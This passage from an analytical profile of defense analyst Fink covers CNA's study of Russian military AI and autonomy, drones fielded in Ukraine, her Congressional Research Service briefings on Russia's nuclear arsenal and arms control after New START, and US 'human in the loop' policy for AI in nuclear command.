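So about a fifth had reached production, and more than half were not yet at the stage of a fielded prototype.

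"AI-enabled" is also too strong a label for the list in the appendix. Edmonds and colleagues openly stated that they included any system a source had associated with AI or autonomy, because they wanted to show the breadth of Russian activity. The table includes an underwater vehicle described as remote-operated and a drone for rescuing people from burning buildings. It also lists a self-driving Kamaz truck as in production, though the report's own profile describes tests at a university site with a driver on board, and the researchers found no mention of a military use in the online sources. The appendix is useful as a list of things to investigate, but it gives far too high a count of Russian AI weapons.

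### Russia's position on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Russia attended every meeting until September 2020, when it tried to have the session postponed and then did not take part. It opposed any new binding rules. Its diplomats argued that states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, and that a ban based on a poor definition could hold back useful civilian technology. They maintained that existing humanitarian law already applied and was sufficient. They also called the discussion premature because the weapons did not yet exist.

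The argument about definitions has some merit, as the Altius shows. A rule against "AI weapons" might cover a drone that plans its own route to a target chosen by a pilot, but miss a simple mine that explodes without anyone choosing the victim. But disagreement over a definition is a reason to negotiate one, and Edmonds and colleagues found that Russia had contributed nothing constructive to those negotiations. The claim that the weapons did not exist is also hard to reconcile with the statements of Russian generals and manufacturers, who were promising them at home. Russia did express support for "meaningful human control", a phrase many states accept. The team doubted that governments could agree on what "meaningful" required without politicizing it.

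Edmonds and colleagues expected Russia to keep opposing limits for as long as autonomous systems remained a budget priority, and it has. In November 2025, Russia voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The United States also voted against it, so the report's description of Russia as unusually uncooperative now seems less accurate.

### A German review

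Artiom Hildebrandt (2021), in a German review also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, called the study a comprehensive overview. He highlighted the leading role of state companies and Russia's interest in dominating information on the battlefield. He observed that Russian leaders do not usually disclose how far their AI systems have progressed, so the study had to rely on limited information. The review is mostly summary, with little criticism.

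In one place Hildebrandt overstated how radical the Russian plans were, writing that networked AI systems were supposed to replace people almost completely at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. The report describes speculation about full replacement only at the lower levels. At the strategic level, it describes AI that collects and analyzes information for human leaders.

### The evidence from Ukraine

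Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began nine months after the report came out. Edmonds and colleagues had noted that Russia lacked a true strike drone in Syria, and that Azerbaijan's victory over Armenian forces in 2020 had made the Defense Ministry want more attack drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they have a target and then crash into it. The Lancet, one such munition that Appendix D lists as a fielded prototype, became one of Russia's main weapons against Ukrainian artillery. The Okhotnik, a far more ambitious 20-ton stealth drone, was less successful. A Russian official had expected deliveries to begin in 2024, but in October of that year a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently after its operators lost control of it.

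The V2U, a small attack drone, is better evidence on autonomy. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself, using a computer module made by the American company Nvidia. If the report is correct, Russia had begun using a kind of weapon its diplomats had said did not exist. But Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such threats, and the module shows only that the drone can run demanding software, not how often it attacks without a person's approval.

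CNA had also concluded that Russia might not be a primary driver of AI innovation but would invest in it and exploit new developments. The drone's dependence on an American module supports this judgment and suggests that Russia can field AI weapons despite weaknesses in its own technology base, as long as it can get the parts.

The war gives less support to Zarudnitsky's idea that autonomy is inevitable. Electronic jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, which is a strong reason to let the drone finish an attack alone. But by 2025 Russian units were also making heavy use of drones that a person steers all the way to the target through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot cut off. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so the case for autonomy remains. Even so, the cable has let Russia keep human operators in many attacks where the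 theorists of 2021 might have expected machines to take over.

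## Work for Congress since leaving CNA

Fink stopped working on CNA's study of Russian wartime debates in February 2024, and by April 1 she had a byline at the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Her earliest known paper there, *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* (2024), gives her title as Analyst in U.S. Defense Policy.

The CRS analyst and the former CNA researcher are probably the same person, though this is an inference. The name and specialty match, the dates fit, and Fink had earlier volunteered in the CRS division that covers defense. The analyst's April 2026 paper on Russia's arsenal also links to an April 2020 CNA report, apparently the one Fink wrote with Michael Kofman and Jeffrey Edmonds, but this is weaker evidence because anyone writing on the subject might cite that report.

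The American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the European Leadership Network have outdated online biographies that still describe her as a research analyst at CNA. The latest paper with her byline came out on April 22, 2026, which confirms her post up to that date.

### What the papers are for

CRS writes for members of Congress and their staff, who may know little about the weapons budgets and treaties Congress votes on. Most of Fink's papers are two-page briefings. They explain a program or a dispute, report what the main participants think, and list things Congress "may consider", without recommending a policy.

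Her paper on the Strategic Posture Commission is typical. In October 2023 the commission, a 12-member bipartisan panel Congress had created to review US nuclear strategy, warned that the United States would face two nuclear rivals of similar rank, Russia and China, and made more than 80 recommendations. Fink summarized the recommendations and reported criticism of the commission. Some analysts thought it had understated the threat and wanted the United States to stop complying with New START. Others thought it had put weapons ahead of diplomacy, or that proposals such as road-mobile missiles were impractical. Fink did not take a side, and came closest to criticism when she noted that the commission had offered no cost estimates.

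In 2017, Fink argued under her own name for stronger NATO conventional forces and a working crisis channel with Moscow. Her CRS papers make no such proposals because the format doesn't allow them, so their absence doesn't show that she has changed her mind.

Analysts also inherit papers from their predecessors. A library catalog lists Fink as the author of *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, but the series goes back at least to 2018, years before she joined. The January 2024 version (Congressional Research Service, 2024), issued before her first known byline, includes a passage about General John Hyten that reappears word for word in the May 2024 version. Both versions also call General Mark Milley the "Commander" of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, when his title was chairman. A sentence in one of these papers may therefore not be Fink's wording, let alone her opinion.

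The papers' neutrality makes them useful to people arguing for a policy. In *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (2026), Representative John Garamendi wants to change how Congress handles nuclear policy. He cites a 2025 CRS report by Fink for the basic fact that the Defense Department and the Energy Department jointly manage US nuclear weapons.

### Russia's arsenal

Fink's CRS work is closest to her earlier research in a briefing on Russian nuclear weapons. The first version was the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* (2024), from May of that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from April, is the twelfth. The main estimates in the two versions are:

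| Warheads | May 2024 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian strategic, deployed | About 1,710 (nongovernmental) | About 1,718 (Federation of American Scientists) |
| Russian strategic, other figures | 1,112 in reserve (nongovernmental) | About 2,600 deployed and in reserve (US Strategic Command) |
| Russian nonstrategic, official US estimate | 1,000 to 2,000 | Up to 2,000 |
| Russian nonstrategic, nongovernmental | 1,558 | 1,477 |
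| US, deployed | About 1,770 | About 1,770 |

Where the figures differ, Fink lists them together with their sources but does not resolve the difference. The two nonstrategic figures for 2026 do not conflict, since "up to 2,000" is a ceiling. The strategic figures are harder to reconcile. Adding deployed and reserve warheads from the 2024 version gives about 2,800, roughly 200 more than the total that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, gave Congress in March 2026. The gap could reflect different methods or a real change, but the paper does not include enough information to tell which.

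The Federation of American Scientists, a nongovernmental group, counts 1,718 deployed Russian warheads, but that figure is not directly comparable to the New START limit of 1,550. The treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, while the federation counts the weapons stored at bomber bases. Fink reports the State Department's judgment that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2025 and likely exceeded it toward the end of the year, but not on a large scale.

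Fink says it is unknown how the Russian military will turn the doctrine revised in November 2024 into plans. Her research at CNA had the same limitation, because Russia publishes its doctrine but keeps its plans secret.

Fink quotes two US intelligence statements on the danger of nuclear use in Ukraine, one on how likely it is and one on how dangerous escalation would be. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency considered Russian use very unlikely unless the leadership saw an existential threat to the regime. The intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment called an "escalatory spiral", in Ukraine or a new conflict, the most dangerous threat Russia posed to the United States.

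The 2026 version also updates the account of Russia's experimental weapons. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, Russia tested its nuclear-powered cruise missile and its autonomous underwater system in 2025. The intelligence community also noted "multiple failed tests of new systems", so the fact that Russia has tested a weapon is weak evidence that it works.

Some of the material reflects her background. Both versions explain strategic deterrence much as she had in 2017, and mention the "ladders" of escalation that Western researchers have found in Russian military writing. Neither uses the phrase "escalate to de-escalate", which she and her CNA colleagues had called simplistic. The opening changes with the administration in office. The 2024 version begins with the Biden administration's description of Russia as an "acute threat", and the 2026 version with a passage from the Trump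 administration's defense strategy.

In November 2024 Fink wrote about Russia's threats in *Russia's Nuclear and Coercive Signaling During the War in Ukraine*. After the Oreshnik strike on Dnipro, Putin said Russia would keep testing the missile in combat. Pentagon officials replied that they took the rhetoric seriously but would keep focusing on Ukraine's battlefield needs.

### Arms control after New START

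New START expired on February 5, 2026. Three weeks later, Fink updated *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing on what might follow the treaty.

The treaty had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, ending the inspections and data exchanges that provided most of the treaty's verification. Russian officials still promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing them after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. On the day it expired, President Donald Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. Russian officials repeated the conditional offer on February 11.

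Some members of Congress wanted both countries to keep observing the limits while they negotiated a new treaty. Others cited Russia's record of noncompliance and wanted the Pentagon to prepare for a future without limits. Fink set out several issues relevant to this choice.

One issue is how quickly each side could expand its deployed arsenal. Both countries keep reserve warheads that they could "upload", or mount on missiles and bombers they already have. Fink's 2024 briefing on Russia gave nongovernmental estimates of 1,938 reserve warheads for the United States and 1,112 for Russia. By those estimates, the United States could add more, and the threat of a Russian upload looks less one-sided than some of the debate suggests. The United States is also replacing its missiles, bombers and submarines, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that U.S. nuclear forces could cost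 more than $95 billion a year.

Another issue is Russia's nonstrategic weapons, which New START never covered. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits on them. US officials have considered an agreement covering every type of warhead, but it would probably require intrusive inspections because small warheads in storage bunkers, unlike missile silos, can't be seen from space. When the two governments last held regular talks, in 2021, Russia wanted to include missile defense and nonnuclear weapons, which the American proposal left out.

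China complicates any new limit. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China might have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. The Strategic Posture Commission wanted the United States to decide what forces it needed against Russia and China before deciding what limits it could accept. That order is reasonable for planners, but it postpones negotiations for as long as they disagree, while Russia has no binding limit.

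When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it insisted that further reductions come only through a treaty, which requires a two-thirds Senate vote. Fink noted that the executive branch can still make nonbinding political commitments without the Senate. These could include a mutual promise to stay under New START's limits, but a later president could easily drop it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on November 19, has no byline and is credited only to CRS. It covers hotlines, warnings before missile tests and similar measures meant to prevent an accidental war. By May 2026 the United States had proposed a shared launch-notification system and crisis channel to Russia, China, Britain and France, but the countries had not reached consensus. China reportedly gave Washington little notice before testing a submarine-launched missile in July.

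On November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Fink had recommended in 2017 that the United States and Russia reaffirm this statement. They did so in June 2021, and again with Britain, France and China in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and began making nuclear threats, so the promised dialogue probably matters more than the statement.

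### The authority to launch

The briefing on launch authority covers US nuclear decision-making. Only the president can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons, and CRS traces this power to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Military advisers may counsel the president, but they must then transmit and carry out the order. When he led Strategic Command, Hyten described his job as giving advice.

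If a satellite detected what looked like a missile attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other advisers, who would describe and assess the attack. The head of Strategic Command would explain the options for a response. The president would then choose one or decide to wait, and nobody in the conference could veto that decision.

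Fink's byline appears on the Congressional Research Service's August 15, 2025 primer on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, connect decision-makers, and carry orders to nuclear forces. The January 8, 2026 version has the same passage on artificial intelligence but no byline, so only the earlier version is certainly hers.

By one estimate, the American network consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that running and modernizing it would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The network's warning system relies on two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. For example, an infrared satellite detects the heat of a launch, and a radar then tracks the missile. A fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other, which protects against false alarms.

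### AI and the "human in the loop"

In the "Human in the Loop" section of her primer, Fink addresses the concern of some members of Congress that an autonomous system might one day authorize a launch. She responds with three statements of US policy that cover different parts of the process.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Read literally, the word "informing" requires a person to take part in judging whether a warning is real, as well as in launching the missiles.

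Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 is narrower. In it, Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named the functioning of the weapons, checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision, but did not mention the warning stage. The section is a statement of policy, so it sets a standard for the Pentagon without banning any particular system.

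The third statement came from General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Russian military writers in CNA's 2021 study wanted to divide work between AI and humans in much the same way.

This arrangement looks weakest when time is short. If software sorts the sensor data and ranks the options, a president with a few minutes to decide may have little basis for disagreeing with it, yet the policy would be satisfied because the president is still in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, makes the related criticism that the five main nuclear powers have all endorsed human control in some form but have no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations. The commitment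 keeps a machine from replacing the president, but it does not specify how many humans should be involved or give anyone else a say in the launch.

The Trump administration has kept the policy. In May 2026 it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions and for executing them. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but two years later the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether either country had done anything to follow up.
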